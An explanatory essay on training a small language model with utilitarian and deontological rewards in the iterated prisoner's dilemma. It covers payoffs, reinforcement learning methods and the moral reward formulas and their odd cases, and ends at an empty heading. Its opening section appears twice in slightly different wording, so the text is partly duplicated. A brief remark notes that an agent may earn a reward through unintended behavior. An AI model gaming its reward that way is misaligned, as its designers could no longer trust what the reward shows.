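# Utilitarian and deontological rewards for training language-model agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

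## What is an iterated dilemma, and how can a model be rewarded for moral behavior in one?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game played over many rounds. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting always earns a player more points in that round than cooperating would, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Philosophers and social scientists have long used the game to model situations in which private interest conflicts with the common good. Computer scientists also use it to train artificial agents, including agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

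An agent in training normally receives its own game points as its reward, but a researcher can instead compute the reward from a moral criterion. The central experiment on this subject, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), used two such criteria: the combined points of both players, and a rule against defecting on an opponent who has just cooperated.

### A single round

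The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, studied the game without the story in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make the game easier to explain to psychologists.

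Silence corresponds to cooperating and confession to defecting. Tennant and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns one extra point whatever the other player does, which makes it the dominant move in game theory terms. It also lowers the other player's score by three points in both cases. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

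Whatever the exact payoffs, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector gets the most points, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then a lone cooperator. Many authors also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least as many points as the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. This game meets that condition, because two players who took turns defecting on each other would each average 2 points a round, compared with 3 if they always cooperated.

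### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, a player can use each move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves. If both players know when the game will end, defecting is the best move in the last round, because no later round remains in which to punish it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. People don't reliably play this way, and Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not settle into constant defection. If the game has no known end, there is no known last round to reason back from, and cooperation can be the better choice even for a player who cares only about points.

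Tit-for-tat is a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose that it is about to cooperate and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 1 point in each round after that, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always cooperating earns more than always defecting whenever *p* is above one third. At *p* = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 and 13.

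Researchers also use simpler fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that picks at random. None of these three responds to the other player's moves, so a player who wants only to maximize points should always defect against them. The same player has a reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues made tit-for-tat their main training opponent because it is forgiving, defends itself and is easy to interpret, and they hoped models would learn reciprocity from playing against it. They repeated the core training against the other three opponents. They also trained two language models against each other, where the results are harder to predict because each model's opponent keeps changing as it learns.

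### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A researcher can make it a player by describing the game in a prompt and treating the model's answer as a move. Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. They chose a small model because they reasoned that many deployed agents will have to run on individual devices using little computing power.

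The prompt describes a game with "another agent A", shows the payoff table, and gives each player's move and points from the previous round. It never mentions the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection. The two moves are labeled only "action1" and "action2", as a precaution against the model simply recalling what it learned about the game in its original training. The prompt ends with an instruction to choose one action and give no explanation.

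The model's instructions were to choose the action that would "achieve the highest possible score in points", and this wording stayed the same when the reward was a moral one. The moral criterion existed only in the program that computed the reward. An agent trained on a moral reward was therefore learning to act against the most natural reading of its instructions, at least wherever defecting would have scored higher.

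In reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, the state is what the agent knows before it moves. Here the state is each player's previous move, so there are four possible states. A policy is a rule that assigns each state a probability for each available move. A complete strategy in this game is therefore four numbers, the probability of cooperating in each state. Tit-for-tat is the policy that assigns 1 to the two states where the opponent last cooperated and 0 to the other two. The language model's policy has the same form, except that billions of weights produce the probabilities and the model can also answer with something that isn't a move. Tennant and colleagues penalized such answers by 6 points, the largest penalty in the experiment, and left them out of the history shown to the opponent.

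### How a reward changes the model

In each training cycle, the model reads a prompt and samples an answer from its current probabilities. The program computes a reward for that answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with better-than-expected rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Sampling matters because the model can learn about a move only by sometimes making it.

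Left alone, this process can damage the model. It starts out able to write coherent text, and a narrow reward gives it no reason to stay that way. The usual remedy is a penalty for drift. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard objective, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ original policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The multiplier β sets the price of moving. With a large β the model stays close to where it began, and with a small one it has more freedom to chase reward.

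Several named techniques recur in these experiments:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) limits the size of each update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the method compares the new probability of a sampled action with the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. In language-model training it usually relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect.
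- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) makes training cheaper. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices inserted into each layer.

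Tennant and colleagues used PPO with a drift penalty and LoRA, training weights equal to about 5% of the model's parameters on a single graphics processor. Each run had 1,000 episodes, and each episode began from a random state. When the opponent was tit-for-tat, the model played five rounds per episode before an update, or about 5,000 moves per run, which is little experience by reinforcement learning standards.

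Language-model training normally treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, as Lambert explains, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. In the iterated dilemma it does, because each move becomes part of the next state. What the agent can learn therefore depends on whether the algorithm credits a move for rewards in later rounds. One-step learning credits each move only with the reward from its own round. When a one-step learner playing for points defects against tit-for-tat, it encounters the retaliation only as a new state, in which defecting again earns one point more than cooperating. The training does not connect the retaliation to the defection that caused it, so the calculation that favored cooperation above *p* = 1/3 plays no part in the training.

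### Game reward and intrinsic reward

The points in the payoff table are the game's own, or extrinsic, reward. An agent that trains on its own share of the points trains on a selfish reward. An intrinsic reward comes instead from a criterion assigned to the agent. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, compare the two to the rewards of a job, where pay is extrinsic and intellectual enjoyment is intrinsic. Earlier researchers, working outside ethics, used an intrinsic reward for curiosity, which the agent received whenever it reached an unfamiliar state.

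A reward is intrinsic if it isn't one of the game's own payoffs, though it can be calculated from both players' points. The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because a person still writes the formula and the training program applies it from outside the model. Whether the trained model ends up with anything like an inner value is a separate question, and only its behavior can help answer it.

The two criteria come from rival traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, judge an act by its consequences and hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Points represent welfare in the game, so a utilitarian agent should maximize the sum of both players' payoffs, regardless of who gets them.

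Deontologists, following Immanuel Kant, hold that certain acts are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. Tennant and colleagues chose one such norm for the game, conditional cooperation, which forbids defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. They concede in *Hybrid Approaches* that turning moral theories into elementary reward functions simplifies them, but add that the theories already simplified human life.

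### Why write the values down?

Most work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values, has instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people mark which of a model's answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training the first model. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

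Tennant and colleagues object that nobody in this process states the values, which are implicit in the ratings and then in the reward model's weights. The ratings are expensive to collect, the raters may not represent anyone but themselves, and people's preferences are complicated and often inconsistent. A model that learns to give agreeable answers may only be mimicking its users' morals. With an explicit reward, anyone can read, dispute or replace the formula, and training needs no raters.

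Tennant and colleagues also don't want to return to hard-coded rules. In *Hybrid Approaches*, they use Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human to show why: nobody has a general definition of harm that a machine could apply, and conflicting rules can leave the machine unable to act. A moral reward is meant as a middle course, in which people state the principle and the agent learns by trial and error how to satisfy it.

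I think the transparency argument is sound as far as the reward goes, but it doesn't extend to the agent.

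## What is an iterated dilemma, and how can a model be rewarded for moral behavior in one?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play many rounds of the same game. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Defecting always earns a player more points in that round than cooperating would, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Philosophers and social scientists have long used the game to model situations in which private interest conflicts with the common good. Computer scientists also use it to train artificial agents, including ones built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

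An agent in training normally receives its own game points as its reward, but a researcher can instead compute the reward from a moral criterion. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the central experiment on the subject, used two such criteria: the combined points of both players, and a rule against defecting on an opponent who has just cooperated.

### A single round

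The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), about two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game without the story at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make it easier to explain to psychologists.

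Silence corresponds to cooperating and confession to defecting. Tennant and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 points against a cooperator, where cooperating would earn 3, and 1 point against a defector, where cooperating would earn 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point than cooperating and lowers the other player's score by three. Game theorists call a move dominant when it is the better choice against every move the other player could make. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

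The order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. Any game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector scores highest, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then a lone cooperator. Some authors also require mutual cooperation to give each player at least the average of the two payoffs when only one player defects. This game meets that condition, because two players who took turns betraying each other would average 2 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

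### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish the other player's earlier moves. If both players know which round is last, a player who cares only about points does best by defecting in that round, because no later round remains in which to be punished. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. People don't reliably play this way, and Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not settle into constant defection. If the game has no known end, there is no known last round to reason back from, and even a player who cares only about points can do better by cooperating.

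This is easy to calculate against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and after each round there is a probability *p* of another. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. A player who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 1 point in each round after that, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns more whenever *p* is above one third. At *p* = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 13 for defecting.

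Researchers also use simpler fixed opponents that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. None of these responds to the other player's moves, so a player who only wants points should always defect against them. Of the four opponents, only tit-for-tat gives such a player a reason to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues made it their main training opponent because it is forgiving, defends itself and is easy to interpret, and they hoped that playing against it would teach models reciprocity. They repeated the core training against the other three. They also trained two language models against each other, which makes the outcome harder to predict because both models keep changing as they learn.

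### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A researcher can make it a player by describing the game in a prompt and treating the model's answer as a move. Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. They chose a small model because they thought many deployed agents would have to run efficiently on individual devices.

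The prompt describes a game with "another agent A", shows the payoff table, and lists each player's last move and the points it earned. It does not use the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperation" or "defection". It labels the two moves only "action1" and "action2", to keep the model from simply recalling text about the famous game from its original training. The prompt ends with a request to choose one action without explaining the choice.

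The prompt tells the model to pick the action that will "achieve the highest possible score in points", and this wording stayed the same when the reward was a moral one. The moral criterion appeared only in the program that computed the reward. An agent trained on a moral reward was therefore learning to act against the most natural reading of its instructions, at least wherever defecting would have scored higher.

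In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, the state is what the agent knows before it moves. Here the state is each player's previous move, so there are four possible states. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available move in each state. A complete strategy in this game is therefore four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in each state. For tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the two states where the opponent last cooperated and 0 in the other two. The language model's policy is more complicated because the model can also answer with something that isn't a move. Tennant and colleagues gave such answers a reward of −6, the lowest in the experiment, and left them out of the history shown to the opponent.

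### How a reward changes the model

Training repeats a cycle. The model reads a prompt and samples an answer according to its current probabilities, and the program computes a reward for that answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers with better-than-expected rewards more likely and the others less likely. Sampling matters because the model can learn about a move only by sometimes making it.

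Left alone, this process can damage the model. It starts out able to write coherent text, and a narrow reward gives it no reason to stay that way. The usual remedy is a penalty for drift. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard objective, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ original policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The multiplier β sets the price of moving. With a large β the model stays close to where it began, and with a small one it has more freedom to chase reward.

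The most common algorithm for the update step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The version in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) computes the ratio of a sampled action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This limits how far a single batch of experience can move the policy. PPO usually relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group.

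LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for either one. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the model's original weights and trains only small matrices inserted into each layer.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model using PPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They used LoRA, which trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model has, on a single graphics processor. Each run had 1,000 episodes, each starting from a random state. Against tit-for-tat, the model played five rounds per episode before an update, or about 5,000 moves per run.

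Language-model training methods don't fit a repeated game perfectly. As Lambert explains, they normally treat one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In the iterated dilemma, each move becomes part of the next state, so what the agent can learn depends on whether the algorithm credits a move for rewards in later rounds. One-step learning credits each move only with the reward from its own round. When a one-step learner playing for points faces retaliation from tit-for-tat, it treats the retaliation as a new state in which defecting again earns one point more. The training doesn't connect the retaliation to the defection that caused it, so it never accounts for the long-run advantage of cooperating.

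### Game reward and intrinsic reward

The points in the payoff table are the game's own, or extrinsic, reward. An agent trained only on the points it earns for itself has a selfish reward. An intrinsic reward comes instead from a criterion assigned to the agent. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares the two to the rewards of a job, where pay is extrinsic and intellectual enjoyment is intrinsic. Earlier research outside ethics used an intrinsic reward for curiosity, which an agent received whenever it reached an unfamiliar state.

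An intrinsic reward is still a formula that a person writes and the training program applies from outside the model. The formula can use both players' points from the game. Calling the reward "intrinsic" does not imply that the trained model ends up with anything like an inner value.

The two criteria come from rival traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, judge an act by its consequences and hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. In the game, points represent welfare, so a utilitarian agent should maximize the sum of both players' payoffs, regardless of who gets them.

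Deontologists, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, hold that agents have duties and must not do certain things, whatever the consequences. Tennant and colleagues based their deontological reward on a single norm of this kind, conditional cooperation, which forbids defecting against an opponent who cooperated last time. Both this reward and the utilitarian one capture little of the theories behind them. Tennant and colleagues concede in *Hybrid Approaches* that turning moral theories into elementary reward functions simplifies them, but add that the theories were already simplifications of human life.

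### Why write the values down?

Most work on aligning language models with human values has instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training the first model. Training the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, required comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

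Tennant and colleagues object that nobody in this process states the values, which remain implicit in the ratings and then in the weights of the reward model. The ratings are expensive to collect, the raters may be an unrepresentative sample, and people's preferences are complicated and often inconsistent. A model that gives agreeable answers after this training may only be mimicking its users' morals. With an explicit reward, anyone can read, dispute or replace the formula, and the training needs no raters.

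Tennant and colleagues also don't want to return to hard-coded rules. Using Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human as an example, they argue that nobody has a general definition of harm that a machine could apply, and that conflicting rules can leave a machine stuck. They present the moral reward as a middle course, in which people state the principle and the agent learns by trial and error how to satisfy it.

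A transparent reward does not necessarily make the agent transparent, though. Anyone can check the formula in a minute, but the trained policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, as it is after RLHF, and an agent may earn the reward through behavior its designer never intended. Computed rewards are also less unusual than the contrast with RLHF suggests. Lambert describes a now-common stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks such as math problems whose answers a program can check. A moral reward in a matrix game works in much the same way mechanically, except that a sum of points is someone's proposal about what morality requires, while a correct math answer is the result the designer wanted.

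Tennant and colleagues concede that explicit rewards are less general than human feedback, because somebody has to specify a reward for each environment, while human raters can compare answers about anything. In the dilemma, the reward takes only a line or two of code, because there are two moves and a table of every outcome. An agent that answers email or negotiates a contract has no such table, and they leave open how to get one for open-ended tasks without losing control of the moral principle. They hope that values learned in one game will carry over to others, which would spare designers some of the work. In a later position paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) add that predefined rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to the needs of different users. They propose using explicit rewards as the foundation and adding learned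 reward models for the preferences of particular users.

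## How are the two moral criteria written as rewards, and what does each ask for?

Training needs a number for every answer the model gives, and a short formula supplies it. Let *M* be the agent, *O* the opponent and *t* the current round. For a legal move, Tennant and colleagues computed the rewards as follows:

selfish reward = *M*'s points in round *t*

utilitarian reward = *M*'s points in round *t* + *O*'s points in round *t*

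deontological reward = −ξ if *M* defects in round *t* and *O* cooperated in round *t* − 1, and 0 otherwise

The size of the penalty, ξ (xi), was set to 3. Any answer other than a legal move earned −6 under every reward. The experiments also included a blended reward, which subtracted the deontological penalty from the agent's own points.

Both moral formulas predate the experiment with language models. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) used them for much simpler learning agents, which could only cooperate or defect and so needed no penalty for illegal answers. It set ξ to 5, close to the largest payoff in its games. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) kept that value and found that smaller ones did not change the overall results.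 This is unsurprising when the rule is the whole reward, because a legal move can then earn only −ξ or 0, and any positive ξ ranks the moves in the same order. The size of ξ matters more when the reward also includes other numbers, such as game points or the penalty for an illegal answer.

### Illegal answers

Tennant and colleagues let the model write any two tokens, the length of "action1", and penalized any output that wasn't a legal move. They tried penalties of 6, 15 and 100 points, and chose the combination of settings that gave the most stable training. They could have blocked every token except the two legal moves, but thought this too restrictive, especially for safety-critical uses, because a model confined to permitted answers might hide undesirable behavior.

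The −6 penalty for an illegal answer is harsher under some rewards than others. A legal move earns at least 2 under the utilitarian reward, 0 under the selfish one and −3 under the deontological one. An illegal answer is therefore 8 points worse than the worst legal move in utilitarian training, but only 3 points worse in deontological training.

A penalty for illegal moves can't help a model that never produces a legal one, because every answer earns the same −6 and the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce. Tennant and colleagues ran into this problem in about one in six of their early runs and left those runs out of their analysis.

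In slides for a conference talk on the experiment, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) specify that the agent cannot refuse to choose a move. A refusal would count as an illegal answer, and the deontological reward would penalize it twice as heavily as betraying a cooperator. The penalty is larger because the game can't continue without a move, not because of any moral theory.

### The eight possible cases

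Each reward depends on at most three moves: the opponent's previous move and both players' current moves. Each move can be cooperation (C) or defection (D), which makes eight cases. Tennant and colleagues published the formulas but not the value in each case, so the table and calculations that follow are derived here from their formulas and payoffs.

| Opponent's previous move | Agent's move | Opponent's current move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological |
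|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C | C | D | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | D | C | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| C | D | D | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| D | C | C | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D | C | D | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | D | C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | D | D | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The selfish and utilitarian values are the same in the top four rows as in the bottom four, because neither formula uses the opponent's previous move. The deontological value never depends on the opponent's current move. Tennant and colleagues rescaled and normalized the rewards during training, so the model didn't train on these exact numbers, but rescaling preserves their order and relative spacing.

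### Paying one point to give three

Under the utilitarian reward, against a cooperator, cooperating earns 6 and defecting earns 4. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 2. Cooperating therefore earns 2 more than defecting whatever the opponent does, so it is the dominant move, just as defection is under the selfish reward.

The reason is easier to see if the game is described as a donation game, in which each player starts the round with 1 point and can give it up so that the other player receives 3. If both give up their point, each ends with 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 points. If only one does, that player ends with 0 and the other with 4. If neither does, both keep their 1 point. These are the payoffs of the dilemma, with giving up the point as cooperation. A selfish agent loses 1 point by cooperating. A utilitarian agent also counts the 3 points the other player receives, so it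 sees a net gain of 2.

The utilitarian reward for a round is therefore 2 points, plus 2 for each player who cooperates. The agent controls only the 2 points from its own cooperation. The opponent's cooperation adds 2 points whichever move the agent makes, so in one-step learning that part of the reward is noise.

Both players' points need not count equally. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* describes a family of utilitarian and altruistic rewards that put different weights on the agent's own points and on other players' points. If the agent's own points have a weight of 1 and the opponent's a weight of *w*, cooperating changes the reward by 3*w* − 1 compared with defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better move whenever *w* is above one third, and equal weighting sets *w* to 1, well above that threshold.

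Cooperating still gives the highest total against all four fixed opponents when later rounds are counted. Only tit-for-tat responds to the agent's moves, and it cooperates in return, which adds another 2 points to the next round's total. Defecting could raise the long-run total only against an opponent that responded to cooperation by defecting.

Tennant and colleagues also gave some of their earlier agents a simpler "kindness" reward, which gives ξ for cooperating with anyone and nothing for defecting. In this dilemma, it always favors the same move as the utilitarian reward. An agent can therefore earn the highest possible utilitarian reward by learning to pick the same action every time, without learning anything about welfare or even reading the payoffs.

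### When the highest total requires defection

Cooperation is the utilitarian move here because of the payoffs, and other prisoner's dilemmas can give a different answer. Game theorists write *T* for the payoff of a lone defector, *R* for that of each mutual cooperator, *P* for that of each mutual defector and *S* for that of a lone cooperator. In these symbols, the order that makes a game a prisoner's dilemma is *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Cooperation is dominant under the utilitarian reward if

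2*R* > *T* + *S* > 2*P*

The first inequality makes cooperating better against a cooperator, and the second makes it better against a defector. In this game the three totals are 6, 4 and 2.

That order guarantees neither inequality. If a lone defector earned 7 points instead of 4, the players' total would be 7 when only one defected and 6 when both cooperated. A utilitarian agent should then defect against a cooperator, even though the cooperator would get nothing. The further requirement that mutual cooperation earn the players at least as many points as taking turns to defect would exclude this game.

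That requirement does not cover the second inequality. Suppose mutual defectors earned 2.5 points each instead of 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. Mutual cooperation would still produce the highest total, 6, but mutual defection would produce 5, and a lone cooperator would lower the total to 4. Two utilitarian agents could get stuck defecting on each other, because neither could raise the total by switching alone.

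Neither problem can arise in a game where cooperating always lowers the player's payoff by one fixed amount and raises the opponent's by another. Cooperating then raises the total by *R* − *P*, which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used in 2023 also have this form. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 2 each, and a lone defector earned 4 while the cooperator earned 1. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the opponent 2, which raised the total by 1 point, half as much as in the later experiment.

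Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the move that the utilitarian reward favors varies more. Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on several other games, including a version of Chicken in which two cooperators earn 2 points each, a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1, and two defectors earn nothing. The totals are 4, 5 and 0, so a utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. In another game, called Iterated Defective Coordination, mutual defection produces a combined 8 points, mutual cooperation 2 and mismatched moves nothing. The kindness reward would still favor cooperation every time in both games, unlike the utilitarian reward.

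### One forbidden act

The deontological reward is negative when the agent defects on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. It is zero in the other six of the eight cases, so the agent gets no reward for cooperating, even in response to cooperation.

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* describes deontological ethics as identifying acts as required, permitted or forbidden. The agent has only two legal moves, so forbidding it to defect after the opponent cooperates means requiring it to cooperate. After the opponent defects, the agent may make either move. Tennant and colleagues point out that, under this reward, defecting against a defector is "just as valid as cooperating against a cooperator".

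The deontological reward requires two of the four probabilities that make up a strategy to be 1, those for the states in which the opponent last cooperated. The other two can take any value. Always cooperating therefore earns the maximum reward of zero, as do tit-for-tat and a strategy that always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates half the time after defection. For a one-step learner, the utilitarian reward requires all four probabilities to be 1.

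For an agent trained on the rule, the reward doesn't favor either action after the opponent defects. The agent's behavior there must come from something else, such as the original model's tendencies or what it learned in the other two states.

The two moral rewards never favor opposite moves in this dilemma, and an agent that always cooperates earns the maximum under both. They differ in how they score defection against a defector. When tit-for-tat retaliates, it doesn't break the deontological rule, but it lowers the players' combined payoff for that round by 2 points. A utilitarian could defend the retaliation only if it led the opponent to cooperate more later.

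The reward punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance, and this also matters if the agent takes later rounds into account. Suppose the agent instead earned 3 points for cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and nothing otherwise. Cooperating would still be better by 3 points after the opponent cooperated, and neither move would be better after the opponent defected, so a one-step learner would have the same preferences under both versions. An agent that took later rounds into account would earn more from the bonus when the opponent cooperated more often, so it would have a reason to encourage cooperation. Under the actual formula, the most it can earn is zero, which it can also get by defecting forever against an opponent who always defects.

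Tennant and colleagues also reversed the sign of each moral reward. Their "malicious deontological" agent received a reward of ξ for defecting on an opponent who had just cooperated, and their "anti-utilitarian" agent received the negative of both players' combined points.

### Judging by the previous move

Because the players move simultaneously, the rule combines the agent's current move with the opponent's move from the previous round. In the conference slides, Tennant and colleagues nonetheless describe norm-based agents as following a norm "here & now".

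This delay produces some odd results. If the opponent cooperated last time but both players defect now, the agent still loses 3. If the opponent defected last time and cooperates now, the agent can defect without penalty, even though the payoffs are those of a betrayal, with 4 points for the agent and none for the opponent.

Both situations can occur against tit-for-tat. Suppose the agent has just defected against a tit-for-tat player that cooperated. Tit-for-tat will retaliate by defecting in the next round, but its last move was cooperation, so the rule requires the agent to cooperate. If the agent does, tit-for-tat will cooperate in the following round, but its last move will have been defection, so the rule allows the agent to exploit it by defecting.

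I would still defend the delay because it gives the agent a rule it can follow. The previous move is in the prompt, so the agent always knows what the rule requires. If the rule instead forbade defecting on an opponent who was cooperating in the current round, an agent that couldn't predict the opponent's move would have to cooperate every time to be sure of obeying, and the rule would no longer be conditional in practice.

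Tennant and colleagues call the rule a "reputation-based norm", a name that especially fits their 2024 experiment. Agents in a population of 16 chose their partners, and each knew its partner's latest move, which could have been against another agent, so the rule protected opponents who had cooperated with anyone. In the two-player game with a language model, the opponent's previous move is normally against the agent itself, except in the first round of each episode, when the program supplies a random history. The agent can therefore lose 3 points for defecting after a cooperative move that never took place, but the random history also ensures that training doesn't depend entirely on the agent's own play to produce cooperative opponents.

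The utilitarian reward adds up the points from the current round, so it has no such delay. The formula includes nothing from later rounds, although the slides describe consequentialist agents as maximizing "some long-term outcome in society".

### What a designer has to measure

The utilitarian reward requires both players' points for the current round. In a matrix game, the program can look them up. Tennant and colleagues note that in a real system, the agent would need to observe what the other party received or have a reliable estimate of it. The deontological reward requires only the agent's own move and one remembered move by the opponent, not any payoffs. Tennant and colleagues consider it easier to use where an agent has only its own observations.

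The utilitarian reward is harder to compute than the deontological one but easier to satisfy. An agent can maximize it in this dilemma by always cooperating, without knowing anything about the opponent. An agent that retaliates has to keep track of the opponent's last move to avoid breaking the deontological rule.

Adding the players' points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. Multiplying the opponent's payoffs by one quarter would leave each player's selfish incentives unchanged, since the opponent would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But the agent would now lose 1 point by cooperating and the opponent would gain only 0.75, so the utilitarian move would be to defect. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In the experiment, whoever writes the payoff table settles it, but in a negotiation or a shared household,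 someone would have to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

The deontological rule avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide which acts count as cooperating and defecting. The payoffs make this obvious in the prisoner's dilemma. It is less obvious in Bach or Stravinsky, another game that Tennant and colleagues used for testing, where the players score only if they choose the same option. The first option pays the agent 3 points and the opponent 2, and the second pays the agent 2 and the opponent 3. The test labels the first "cooperate" and the second "defect", though neither is a betrayal in any ordinary sense. An agent that switches to the second option after the opponent chose the first therefore violates the rule, even though the opponent prefers the second.

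## What did these rewards produce in simpler learning agents?

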